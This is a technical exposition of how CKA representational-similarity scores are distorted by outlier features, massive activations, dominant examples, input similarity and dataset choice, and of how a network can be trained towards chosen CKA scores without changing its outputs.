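Take two representations with 4,096 features each. They share one feature with variance v, and the other 4,095 features have variance 1 and are unrelated. By the decomposition into principal components, the population score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{v^2}{v^2+4095}.$$

The shared feature contributes half of the maximum score when its variance v reaches √4095, or about 64 (a standard deviation of 8). It then holds only 1.5 per cent of the total variance.

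In a real layer, the other features have unequal variances, which makes the threshold higher than it is when their variances are assumed equal. In the last column of the table, their total variance is still 4,095 but is spread unevenly, with a participation ratio of 100. The 4,095 in the denominator then becomes 4,095²/100, or about 168,000.

| Standard deviation of the shared feature | Share of total variance | CKA, others equal | CKA, others uneven |
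|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 8.9% | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 38% | over 0.99 | 0.97 |

When the variances are uneven, the feature brings the CKA score to one half at a standard deviation of about 20, compared with 8 when they are even. At a standard deviation of 50, it dominates the score in both cases.

An outlier in only one of the two representations lowers CKA instead. Suppose that two representations have the same 4,096 uncorrelated features, all with a standard deviation of 1, except that one feature has a standard deviation of 50 in the first representation. Their CKA is 0.04, even though every feature in one correlates perfectly with its counterpart in the other.

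### Why the first token matters

A massive activation is nearly constant from one text to the next, so it might seem that centering would remove it. Whether it does depends on which tokens are in the sample. If a fraction f of the tokens carry a value M and the rest have values near zero, the feature's variance is

$$f(1-f)M^2.$$

For LLaMA 2 7B, M is about 2,557. If each text has 4,096 tokens and we count only the massive activation at the first token, f is 1/4,096 and the massive feature's standard deviation is about 40. In Sun and colleagues' measurements, ordinary features have standard deviations of around 0.5, so the massive feature varies about 80 times as much, well beyond the last row of the table.

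Two models with massive activations at the first token will then have nearly the same first principal component, high at first tokens and flat elsewhere. The massive activations can be in different features and have different sizes, because neither affects the correlation. The models' CKA can therefore be close to 1 even if their representations of the other tokens are unrelated. Leaving out the first token, and any other token with a massive activation, removes this source of variance.

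Using only first tokens is not a safe alternative, because the massive value can vary across texts. In LLaMA 2 7B, its standard deviation is 141, which is small compared with its mean but hundreds of times the standard deviation of an ordinary feature. The variation disappears only if every text begins with the same token.

Many researchers average the activations of all tokens in a text to get one vector per text, which divides the massive value by the number of tokens. The massive value then adds about 128 to the average for a text of 20 tokens and about 64 for one of 40, so the first principal component may measure little more than text length. If all texts have the same length, the massive value adds almost the same amount to each average. Centering largely removes this amount, but cosine similarity does not. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language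 Models* (2026) found that averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, even random ones, and therefore excluded the first token.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the share of variance in the first principal component with and without the first token, using texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
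|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |

The result for GPT-2 fits the finding of Sun and colleagues that its massive activations occur only at the first token. In the two Pythia models, leaving out the first token hardly reduces the concentration of variance. A component with 88 per cent of the variance accounts for at least 98 per cent of the sum of squared variances, so two layers that each had such a component would still have a CKA of at least 0.98 if they shared only that component. The remaining concentration could come from other tokens with massive activations or from a feature that varies greatly at every token, and the measurement does not distinguish between them.

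### Removing the features and measuring again

The clearest direct test comes from *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study of distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. The study examines methods that also push the student's internal activations towards the teacher's. These methods require choosing which student layer to pair with which teacher layer, and CKA seems a natural way to choose.

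The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with 28 layers, and the teacher was Qwen3-4B, with 36. The team computed linear CKA between every student layer and every teacher layer on the same sample of token positions from 200 model-written texts. They then removed from each model the 1 per cent of features with the highest average absolute activation over all layers and tokens (20 of the student's 2,048 and 25 of the teacher's 2,560) and recomputed CKA for every pair of layers. Across the five models in the study, the largest feature was between 32 and 83 times the median feature.

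Before the removal, the middle layers of the two models had an average CKA of 0.98, although the student solved about 24 per cent of the problems on a mathematics test and the teacher 83 per cent. The map was also of little use for pairing layers, because almost every combination of middle layers scored about the same. Teacher layer 6 was the closest match for every student layer from 1 to 15.

After the outlier dimensions were removed, the student layers' best matches were closer to the teacher layers at the same relative depth. But teacher layers 16 to 26 were not the best match for any student layer, and the last layers of the two models had a CKA of only 0.38. The outlier dimensions, about 1 per cent of the features, had therefore hidden much of the difference between layers.

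The test covers only one pair of models, and the team did not compare the result with removing a random 1 per cent of features, though the threshold calculation suggests that doing so would change CKA little. The team ranked features by absolute activation, which reflects constant offsets as well as variation, so some of the removed features may have had no effect on CKA.

Removing the outliers also did not make CKA a measure of ability. At the end of training, with the top features removed, the last-layer CKA with the teacher was 0.570 for a student trained only on the teacher's output probabilities and 0.546 for a student trained with the team's own method, although the second student scored 5.55 points higher on the mathematics test. The removed features were also useful in training. When the team left them out of the training objective of a method that matched all layers, the student's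 accuracy fell from 11.3 to 5.6 per cent.

Related models may have the same outliers. Yang and colleagues found that JustRL-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B, two models from the same lineage, share 14 of their top 15 features. A high CKA between a model and its descendant may therefore be partly due to outliers that remained after further training.

There are few direct before-and-after tests of this kind. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2's activations on clean and corrupted text after dropping the five features with the highest variance as a precaution, but reports no scores with those features left in. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) removes leading principal components before comparing language models with brain recordings, but instead of CKA it uses a measure that correlates the distances between examples.

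*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does include a before-and-after test, though not of CKA. The test used pairs of sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many rarely active features, trained from different random seeds on the same layer of Pythia-160M. The paper's measure of shared features rose from 4 per cent to 86 per cent when the first principal component was removed from the activations. The dominant component had therefore hidden agreement, rather than differences as in the distillation study.

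It follows from the algebra that a large enough shared outlier dimension must dominate CKA, and the variance measurements show that many models have one that large. There is much less evidence on how much published scores would change without it.

### What each remedy discards

Researchers have several ways to reduce the effect of outliers. Some give up CKA's invariance to rotation.

| Remedy | What it discards | Invariant to rotation? |
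|---|---|---|
| Leave out tokens with massive activations | those examples | yes, if the choice of tokens is fixed |
| Standardise each feature | differences in variance between features | no |
| Drop the largest features | everything in those features | no |
| Remove the top principal components | everything along those directions | yes |
| Measure after a normalisation layer | the length of each token's vector | not in general |

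Leaving out tokens has the fewest drawbacks where it works, as in GPT-2. In models such as Mixtral-8x7B, massive activations also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of", so checking only the first token is not enough.

Standardising divides each feature by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarity after standardisation agreed better with human judgments of word similarity. For CKA, standardising gives every feature the same variance, but this also amplifies low-variance features that may be mostly noise. It can also discard useful information, such as the learned feature sizes that gave linear CKA its only advantage over CCA in the matching test on translation transformers.

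Standardising features removes CKA's invariance to rotation. For example, rotating two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 3 and 1 by 45 degrees gives two features with equal variances and a correlation of 0.8 in absolute value. CKA between the original and the rotated copy is 1. After both are standardised, it is 0.78, because the original now has equal variance in every direction and the copy does not. Losing this invariance may matter less in transformers than elsewhere, since LayerNorm's learned factors already scale individual features differently.

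Standardising also works poorly if massive activations stay in the sample. In the LLaMA 2 example, dividing by a standard deviation of 40 would shrink the feature's ordinary variation from about 0.5 to about 0.01. The standardised feature would then mostly distinguish the first token from the others.

Dropping features preserves the relative variances of the rest but requires choosing a cutoff. Yang and colleagues dropped 1 per cent of features, while Chan and colleagues dropped five of GPT-2's 768. Ranking features by variance suits CKA better than ranking them by absolute size, which can pick out a feature with a large constant offset that CKA's centering would remove anyway. Dropping features also depends on the outlier being confined to a few of them, and a rotation could spread it over all of them.

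Removing principal components avoids that problem, because the components rotate with the representation. But it also discards the information they hold, which in an image classifier may be the separation between classes. It is also unclear how many components to remove. In the autoencoder test, agreement was 90 per cent after removing two components and 74 per cent after removing twenty. In GPT-2 without the first token, the top component holds only 3.9 per cent of the variance, so there is little reason to remove it.

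There is good evidence that the remaining components matter to the model. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions capture 90 per cent of the variance after block 3. Keeping only the top eight, with about 95 per cent of the variance, raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, from 47 to 3,441. The model had lost almost all of its ability to predict text. This supports comparing models on the components that normally have little effect on CKA. The experiments that set massive activations to zero suggest that the model needs the top components too, and this result does not contradict them.

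Measuring after normalisation works well against massive activations. LLaMA 2 uses RMSNorm, which divides each token's vector by its root mean square, giving it a length of √4096 = 64 before the learned factors apply. The first token's two massive values give its vector a length of about 2,970, so normalisation shrinks the larger value from 2,557 to about 55. If one token in 4,096 is a first token, the massive value contributes only about 0.7 to this feature's variance, while ordinary features have a variance of about 1. With texts of 128 tokens, it contributes about 24, still below the idealised threshold of 64.

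The model applies the learned factors after normalisation, and they can create new outlier dimensions. Kovaleva and colleagues found BERT's outliers at this point, so normalisation does not prevent features that vary greatly at every token.

Researchers can also easily mistake where normalisation has taken place. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Matching*, used CKA to keep a compressed model's activations close to the original's. They avoided activations from before normalisation, partly because of outliers, and used the output of each whole block instead. But in many transformers that output is a running sum that the next layer has not yet normalised, and Sun and colleagues found massive activations in such sums.

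## How can a few examples, or the choice of examples, change the score?

A few examples can determine a CKA score when their activations are much larger than those of the rest, because they create a large principal component. This happens with the first tokens of texts in LLaMA 2 and with images that have a particular background colour. The choice of examples matters even when none of them is unusual, because it determines how much the representations vary along each direction, and therefore how much each direction contributes to the score.

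### Blocks of near-identical layers

The background-colour case began as a finding about network size. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many depths and widths to classify small photographs. ResNets are convolutional networks with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. The team computed CKA between every pair of layers within each network and plotted the scores as a heatmap.

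In small networks the heatmap looked like a checkerboard, because activations taken just after a shortcut connection resemble one another more than they resemble the activations in between. In very deep or very wide networks, a large bright square appeared, mostly in the later layers, which meant that a long run of layers had almost the same representation as measured by CKA. The team called this the block structure. It appeared in every training run, though its size and position varied, and also in networks without shortcut connections. It depended on the size of the network relative to its training data, so narrower networks developed blocks too when the team shrank the training set.

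The high scores inside a block came from the first principal component, which held a large fraction of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing that component almost eliminated the block from the heatmap. In networks without a block, the first component held much less of the variance, and its similarity from layer to layer bore little resemblance to the CKA scores. The high scores alone therefore don't show that the extra layers of a large network do very little, though the team could delete some layers inside a block with little loss of accuracy. The team used a debiased estimator, averaged over batches of 256 test images, so the blocks did not come from each example's product with itself.

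It remained puzzling that layers outside the blocks matched reasonably well between different networks while the blocks did not, even when the networks differed only in their random seed.

### Images with the same background

In 2022 Nguyen and colleagues traced the shared component to a small group of test images. They measured each image's value along the first component of a layer inside a block and found two separate clusters. Most images had small values, while a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These few, the dominant examples, were the same images throughout the block, which explains why its layers had the same first component. In networks without a block, the images formed only one cluster, and those with the largest values differed from layer to layer.

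The dominant images within each network looked alike. In one 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they all had blue backgrounds, while in a network that differed only in its random seed, they had white ones. In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph node tissue, they shared features such as a clear pink background or large dark spots.

To test whether these images caused the block, the team ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by their position along the first component of layer 300, left out the top 10 per cent and computed CKA again. The block disappeared in all three training runs they examined, and in one of them leaving out the top 1 per cent was enough. The networks had not changed, so the block of near-identical layers had depended on which images the team used to compare them.

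A further test isolated the effect of background colour. The team created solid-colour images using the top left pixel of each dominant image. These produced even larger activations than the original photographs. The network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds responded strongly to solid blue but not to solid white, and the other network did the reverse. Neither responded strongly to other colours such as green.

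This also explains why the blocks differ between seeds. Inside the blocks, CKA is close to the squared correlation between the two networks' first components, which mainly separate each network's dominant images from the rest. Suppose the dominant images have blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in the other, each group makes up 5 per cent of the test set, and each has equally large activations in its own network. The correlation between the two components is then about −0.05, which gives a CKA of about 0.003. If half the images in each group were also in the other, CKA would still be only about 0.22. Two networks with the same architecture and almost the same accuracy can therefore have a CKA near zero because their large activations happen to occur for different background colours.

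The dominant images also changed during training. In a 110-layer network, part of the block was visible in the heatmap after one pass through the training data, and the heatmap changed little after the twentieth pass. But the dominant images kept changing until much later, and the block's representations from the first half of training had low CKA with the final ones. So two heatmaps can look the same even when they depend on different images.

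The networks could be accurate without the dominant component. The team added a penalty to training whenever a layer's first component held more than 20 per cent of the variance. This removed the blocks. The 164-layer network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.5 per cent with the penalty and 94.4 per cent without it. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a 218-layer network's accuracy rose from 74.1 to 75.1 per cent with the penalty. The team cautioned that a change to training may affect accuracy in other ways, so these small gains don't show that blocks are harmful. With the penalty, networks trained from different seeds also had more similar representations. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced the blocks too.

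### Dominant examples under other kernels

Using a different kernel changes how dominant examples affect the score but does not remove their effect. Nguyen and colleagues compared the linear kernel with RBF kernels of six bandwidths and with the cosine kernel, the inner product after scaling every example to length 1. The heatmaps looked much alike for a small ResNet but differed considerably for large networks, where the linear kernel gave particularly strong blocks.

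The differences come from the Gram matrices. With the linear kernel, the products between dominant examples are far larger than all other entries. The cosine kernel removes differences in length but not in direction, so it puts the dominant examples in one tight group and the rest in another. With the RBF kernel, dominant examples are far from everything, including one another, because they point the same way but have different lengths. Leaving out the dominant examples eliminated the blocks under every kernel the team tried.

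The number of dominant examples to leave out depends on the network. A batch of 128 images had 14 for a wide ResNet and only 2 for a deep one. Leaving out a fixed 1 per cent of the images would miss most of the 14.

These experiments used networks that were large relative to their small training sets, and Nguyen and colleagues left language models for future work. The background colours lowered CKA between models, but the massive activations of language models can raise it because they often occur at the same tokens in each model.

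### What happens when some of the examples move

Davari and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of displaced examples on CKA. Take a centered representation X with n examples, and make a copy in which a subset S, containing a fraction ρ of the examples, stays in place. Move all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\gamma},$$

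where $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the examples in S and γ is the participation ratio of X.

The proof is short if one starts from the principal components. When c is very large, the displacement accounts for nearly all the variance in the copy, so only one component matters. After centering, each example's position along it is proportional to $t_i=-(1-\rho)$ for examples in S and $t_i=\rho$ for the others. The copy's Gram matrix is then close to $c^2tt^\top$, and CKA approaches

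$$\frac{t^\top Kt}{\lVert t\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F}.$$

The three parts of this fraction are easy to calculate.

1. The squared length of t is $n\rho(1-\rho)^2+n(1-\rho)\rho^2=n\rho(1-\rho)$.
2. The numerator $t^\top Kt$ is the squared length of $\sum_i t_ix_i$. Because X is centered, subtracting ρ from every $t_i$ leaves this sum unchanged. The weights become −1 in S and 0 elsewhere, so the sum is $-n\rho\,\bar x_S$ and the numerator is $n^2\rho^2\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2$.
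3. By the definition of the participation ratio, $\lVert K\rVert_F=\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2/\sqrt\gamma$.

Putting them together gives the limit.

The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is the ratio of the two groups' sizes. The middle factor measures how far the mean of S lies from the overall mean, relative to the average squared length of the examples. The last factor grows with the effective number of dimensions, because any one direction counts for more relative to $\lVert K\rVert_F$ when many directions are equally important.

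The factors depend on one another. A small random subset has a smaller ρ/(1 − ρ) than a large one, but its mean is farther from the centre, and on average these two effects cancel exactly. The limit for a random subset of any size therefore averages $\sqrt\gamma/(n-1)$. With 10,000 examples and a participation ratio of 100, this is 0.001, whether one example moves or half of them do. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, doesn't by itself make the limit small. Davari and colleagues give it as a reason to expect a low limit because it keeps activations small, but it shrinks the numerator and the denominator of the middle factor together.

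The limit can also be high. Suppose the examples already form two equal groups, the distance between the groups accounts for half the variance, and the other half is spread thinly over a great many directions. The middle factor is then 0.5 and γ is about 4, so the limit is 1. Moving these groups farther apart strengthens a contrast that already dominated the score. The formula gives a low score when the displacement creates a contrast that was weak or absent before.

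The direction of the displacement does not appear in the formula, but the displacement's effect on the network depends on it. If the weights of the next layer are at right angles to that direction, the layer's output does not change. Davari and colleagues also show that if a flat boundary separates the two groups, one can choose the direction so that the same boundary still separates them with the same margin. A linear classifier could then be equally accurate on both versions even though the CKA between them is close to 0.

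### One example out of ten thousand

The two groups are interchangeable in the formula, so S can also stand for the examples that move. If a single example $\hat x$ moves, the limit is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat x\rVert^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt\gamma.$$

Moving one example far enough in a copy of a representation can reduce the plug-in CKA between the original and the copy from 1 to almost 0. With 10,000 examples and a participation ratio of 100, moving an example of average length brings CKA toward 10/9,999, or about 0.001.

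How far is enough? Let s be the distance moved, in multiples of the root-mean-square length of the examples, and suppose that the example moves in a direction that no other example uses. Until the score gets close to its limit,

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\gamma s^4/n^2}}.$$

With 10,000 examples, the score falls to 0.71 when $s^2=n/\sqrt\gamma=1{,}000$, which means a distance of about 32 times the root-mean-square length. The required distance grows with the square root of the number of examples, so with 400 examples it is only about 6 times that length.

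An outlier has the opposite effect when the same example is an outlier in both representations. The last column of the table shows this case for two unrelated representations, each with 10,000 examples and a participation ratio of 100. The same example moves by the same relative distance in both, but the direction and the features involved can differ.

| Distance moved (multiples of root-mean-square length) | Original and altered copy | Two unrelated representations |
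|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.02 |
| 31.6 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | over 0.999 |

An outlier 100 times the usual length can make two nearly identical representations score 0.10, or two unrelated ones score 0.99, under plug-in CKA. Almost all of the outlier's influence comes from its product with itself, which debiased CKA leaves out.

Distances of this size do occur. In LLaMA 2 7B, the first token's vector is some 90 times as long as an ordinary token's.

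### Two cubes and a trained classifier

Davari and colleagues first tested the effect on synthetic data. They drew 10,000 random points from a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and another 10,000 from an identical cube whose centre was 1.1 away along one axis. They then moved the second cube in a random direction and used linear CKA to compare the new arrangement with the original. The score quickly dropped below 0.2, even though distances within each cube stayed the same and the cubes remained separate.

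The limit formula gives about 0.11 for this design. Linear CKA should fall below 0.2 at a distance of about 11. That is much larger than the original gap but slightly smaller than 13, the typical distance between two points in the same cube. A displacement that affects half the examples therefore does not have to be extreme to lower the score this far.

The results for RBF CKA depended on the bandwidth. The score also dropped below 0.2 with bandwidths of 1 and 0.5 times the median distance between points, but it did not change with a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance. In so many dimensions, nearly all points are about equally far apart, and with the smallest bandwidth the kernel value at the median distance is exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004. Each point is then similar only to itself, both before and after the move. CKA would be close to 1 for almost any pair of such datasets, so the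 unchanged score is not evidence of robustness. Davari and colleagues also found this bandwidth much less informative in other comparisons.

For a more realistic test, they used a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and took its activations for 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output. A linear classifier separated the ten classes with about 91 per cent accuracy from these activations. They then moved the activations for all images of one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and modified activations quickly fell to about 0, although the same classifier was still more than 90 per cent accurate on both.

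Moving a single image also lowered CKA to near 0, but only at a much greater distance. The team tried distances of up to 5,000. As with massive activations, the added variance is f(1 − f)c², where f is now the fraction of examples that move. This fraction is 0.1 for a class and 0.0001 for a single image, so the image has to move about 30 times as far to add the same variance.

The team made all these displacements by hand and acknowledged that some of them may not arise in many applications. But the blocks in large ResNets show that natural images can produce a similar contrast between a few examples and the rest. When Davari and colleagues later trained a network to reach chosen CKA scores, the network displaced part of one class in much the same way.

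### How the mix of examples changes the score

Outliers have the most extreme effect on CKA, but an ordinary change in the mix of examples can also change the score, because the variance along a direction depends on which examples are in the sample.

The two representations described earlier share one direction of variance 10 and have twenty unrelated directions of variance 1, which gives a population CKA of 0.83. The shared direction might only separate photographs from sketches, with half the examples of each kind. If only a tenth of the examples were sketches instead, the variance along that direction would fall from 10 to 3.6, and CKA would fall to 0.39. CKA would be 0.008 with one sketch in a hundred and 0 with photographs alone, even though the two networks would be the same in every case.

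The choice of classes can also change the score. Two classifiers may separate cats from lorries in similar ways but arrange individual cats differently. Their CKA is then high on a sample with many classes and low on a sample of only cats.

Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar dependence in heatmaps of CKA between the layers of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. The blocks in these heatmaps changed little when they computed CKA on blurred or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, or on CIFAR-100, which has different classes but photographs from the same kind of collection. The heatmaps looked very different when they used the microscope images of Patch Camelyon.

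### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Examples can also raise the score because some of the inputs already resemble one another. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* that this similarity is a confounder, a common cause that makes two representations agree even if the networks have learned nothing in common. For example, two nearly identical photographs will usually have similar activations in the early layers of any network, including an untrained one.

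For a simple layer one can calculate how strong this effect is. Suppose that two networks each multiply the inputs by their own random weights to produce m features. Averaged over the random weights, the inner product of two examples after such a layer is proportional to their inner product before it, so both Gram matrices approximate the Gram matrix of the inputs. If the inputs have participation ratio γ, the CKA between the two layers is about

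$$\frac{m}{m+\gamma+1}.$$

With 512 features and a participation ratio of 10, two independent random layers score about 0.98.

Cui and colleagues demonstrated the problem with the first layer of ResNet-18 on 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two random networks by adding separate random noise to every weight of a trained one. CKA was 0.99 between the random networks but only 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although the second pair should have much more in common. The inputs may not account for all of the 0.99, because with so few images and so many features, the usual CKA estimate is too high even for unrelated representations.

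Davari and colleagues used CKA to compare three networks of the same design. One had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images, one had memorised random labels for them, and one was untrained. CKA between the networks' early layers was fairly high, although their filters looked very different and their features were not equally useful to linear classifiers trained on them.

The correction that Cui and colleagues propose is a regression. Let $K_0$ be the Gram matrix of the inputs themselves. For each representation, they find the multiple of $K_0$ that best fits the Gram matrix K and subtract it:

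$$\tilde K=K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets mean the sum of the entrywise products. The result may no longer be a valid Gram matrix, because subtraction can produce negative eigenvalues. They therefore set the negative eigenvalues to zero, rescale the rest, and compute CKA from the two corrected matrices. The method keeps CKA's invariance to rotation and overall scale. In the demonstration with 20 images, the correction lowered the score of the random pair from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72, which put the pairs in the expected order.

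The team then tested whether the corrected score followed several kinds of similarity between networks more closely.

| Test | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Trained pairs that stood out from random pairs | 24% | 50% |
| Less noisy copies that reliably scored higher than noisier ones | 18% | 29% |
| Rank correlation with similarity of image domains | 0.675 | 0.751 |
| Rank correlation with similarity of languages | −0.231 | 0.717 |
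| Rank correlation with similarity of accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

In the first test, each trained pair consisted of a network trained on ImageNet and one of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The percentages are averages over the blocks of layers in a ResNet. In the third and fourth blocks, the corrected score distinguished every trained pair from the random pairs, while ordinary CKA distinguished none. In the last four blocks, neither did. The second test added increasing amounts of noise to a trained network's weights and compared each noisy copy with the original on 19 kinds of corrupted image.

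The language result shows that comparing CKA across datasets can be misleading. The team fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentences and compared each version with the original model on sentences in its own language. They expected CKA to be lower for languages that differ more from English, the model's largest source of training data. But CKA was surprisingly high for Russian, because similarity among the Russian test sentences raised it. The correction restored the expected order. The correlations are weaker evidence than the first two tests because they rest on only four languages and four image domains. The gain in the last row is too small to matter much in practice.

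Whether to use the correction depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two early layers that both preserve the geometry of their inputs are similar in the sense that CKA measures. Removing that similarity makes sense when researchers want to find out what training added, or when the scores come from different datasets. Cui and colleagues say that ordinary CKA remains meaningful within a single domain, where they expect both versions to support similar conclusions. They also say that in some neuroscience applications, the structure of the inputs is part of what researchers want to compare. If a layer reproduced the input geometry exactly, the regression would leave nothing to compare, so the layer's corrected score would be undefined.

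The correction also assumes that the inputs contribute linearly and additively to each Gram matrix. This is less plausible in deep layers, and the correction helped mostly in shallow ones. Subtracting the previous layer's Gram matrix instead helped in deeper blocks, but it also removes the effects of all earlier layers.

### Scores across 23 datasets

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how far CKA comparisons carry over from one dataset to another. It computed linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets, then correlated the scores between every pair of datasets.

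The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So if one pair of models is more similar than another on one dataset, it is usually more similar on a second dataset too, but there are many exceptions. The scores themselves were less stable. They varied most for pairs in the middle of the range, where scores leave the most room for interpretation, and least for pairs whose average score was very high or very low. An RBF kernel and a method based on distances between examples showed the same trend.

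Rankings carried over well between datasets of varied natural images, but poorly to a dataset of aircraft models and to medical images, which have an unusual visual structure. Even the rankings on ImageNet, the usual choice for such comparisons, were noticeably inconsistent with those on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The way a model was trained mattered more than its architecture or size. Comparisons were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and least consistent between models trained on labelled images and models trained on captioned images. The study suggests that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, so it behaves differently on images outside those categories. But the training method was partly confounded with the training data. For example, only models trained on captioned images had used the largest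 datasets.

The relation between CKA and accuracy also depended on the dataset. On datasets limited to one domain, such as flowers, models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy, and no pair of accurate models had a low CKA score. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low scores. The choice of dataset could therefore change whether a researcher concludes that accurate models converge on one representation.

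Choosing different examples from the same dataset appears to distort the score less. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that a varied subset of 10,000 ImageNet images was enough to estimate linear CKA accurately. It also cites Brown et al. (2024), who found that measuring similarity on only part of a data distribution changed the values but not the ranking of the models. The paper's 64 models were all vision models, so these results do not show how stable language models' scores are when the texts change.

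## Can the score be changed without changing what the network does?

One can raise or lower a network's CKA scores a great deal without changing its outputs. CKA measures representational similarity, which concerns the geometry of the activations. Functional similarity is how closely the outputs of two networks agree on the same inputs. The two can differ because later layers use only some of the variation in a representation, while CKA counts all of it.

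### Directions that do not affect the output

Let x be a layer's activations for one example, and let the next layer multiply them by its weight matrix W. If a direction v is at right angles to the weights of every unit in the next layer, then Wv = 0, and for any distance c

$$W(x+cv)=Wx.$$

Davari and colleagues point out that moving some examples far along v can therefore lower CKA, as in the previous section's displacement formula, without affecting anything downstream.

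When a layer has more features than the next layer has units, its activations can always move along some directions without changing the next layer's output. A layer of 512 features that feeds ten class outputs has at least 502 independent directions of this kind. If the next layer is at least as wide, there may be none, though movement along some directions may still have little effect. In a network with shortcuts, later layers also receive the activations, so a direction is unused only if movement along it affects none of the layers that receive them.

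Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use several changes that leave a network's output exactly the same on every input. One is to add a neuron with any incoming weights and with outgoing weights of zero. Take the earlier representation with one direction of variance 10 and twenty of variance 1, and add an unused neuron of variance 100 that is uncorrelated with the rest. CKA between the original and the expanded representation is

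$$\sqrt{\frac{120}{120+100^2}}\approx 0.11.$$

Adding the same unused neuron to two unrelated representations with these variances raises their CKA from 0 to 100²/(120 + 100²), or about 0.99.

Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, also allow rescaling. Tripling a neuron's incoming weights and bias triples its activation, and dividing its outgoing weights by three cancels the effect on the next layer. In the three-example case from the first section, tripling one feature lowered CKA from 1 to 0.6. Copying a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies also leaves the output the same, but it doubles the neuron's contribution to the Gram matrix.

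As the first section explained, the next layer can undo any invertible linear map of the activations. Davari and colleagues multiplied synthetic activations by random invertible matrices, and linear CKA with the originals fell to about 0 even when the matrix entries had a small mean and a small spread. CKA ignores overall scale, so the effect depends on the ratio of the mean to the spread. If the mean is not zero, every new feature contains the same sum of all the old ones, and with enough features that sum accounts for most of the variance.

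### Training a network towards chosen scores

Davari and colleagues then showed that gradient descent can find such changes in a trained network. They set out to change the network's CKA map, the table of scores between every pair of its layers. They started with a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 85.9 per cent accuracy.

1. They kept a fixed copy of the original network and chose a target map.
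2. They trained the network for 30 passes through the training images to reduce the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\!\left(M_{ij}-M^{\text{target}}_{ij}\right).$$

3. After each training step they adjusted λ, the weight on the second loss, according to the network's accuracy on separate validation images.

The first term is a distillation loss, which penalises differences between the network's output probabilities and those of the fixed copy. The second penalises differences between the current CKA scores $M_{ij}$ and the target scores. For differences of this size, ln cosh is close to half the squared difference.

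The weight λ started at 500. Whenever validation accuracy fell more than a set tolerance below the original, the team multiplied λ by 0.8, which gave more importance to preserving the outputs. Otherwise they divided it by 0.8, which gave more importance to matching the target scores. A larger tolerance brought the map closer to the target but reduced accuracy more.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for three targets: high CKA between the first and last layers, high CKA between all layers, and low CKA between all layers. The RBF kernel bandwidths are fractions of the median distance between examples.

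| Network and version of CKA | Original | First and last raised | All raised | All lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, RBF with bandwidth 0.8 | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Convolutional, RBF with bandwidth 0.4 | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

With linear CKA, the convolutional network lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy. Raising the scores had little effect on accuracy in every case, but lowering them all reduced it by up to 4.2 points with an RBF kernel and 3.5 points in the vision transformer. This may be because a single large contrast shared by all layers raises every score at once, while lowering every score requires each layer to differ from all the others.

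Sampling bias does not explain these results, because the team used a debiased estimator averaged over small batches.

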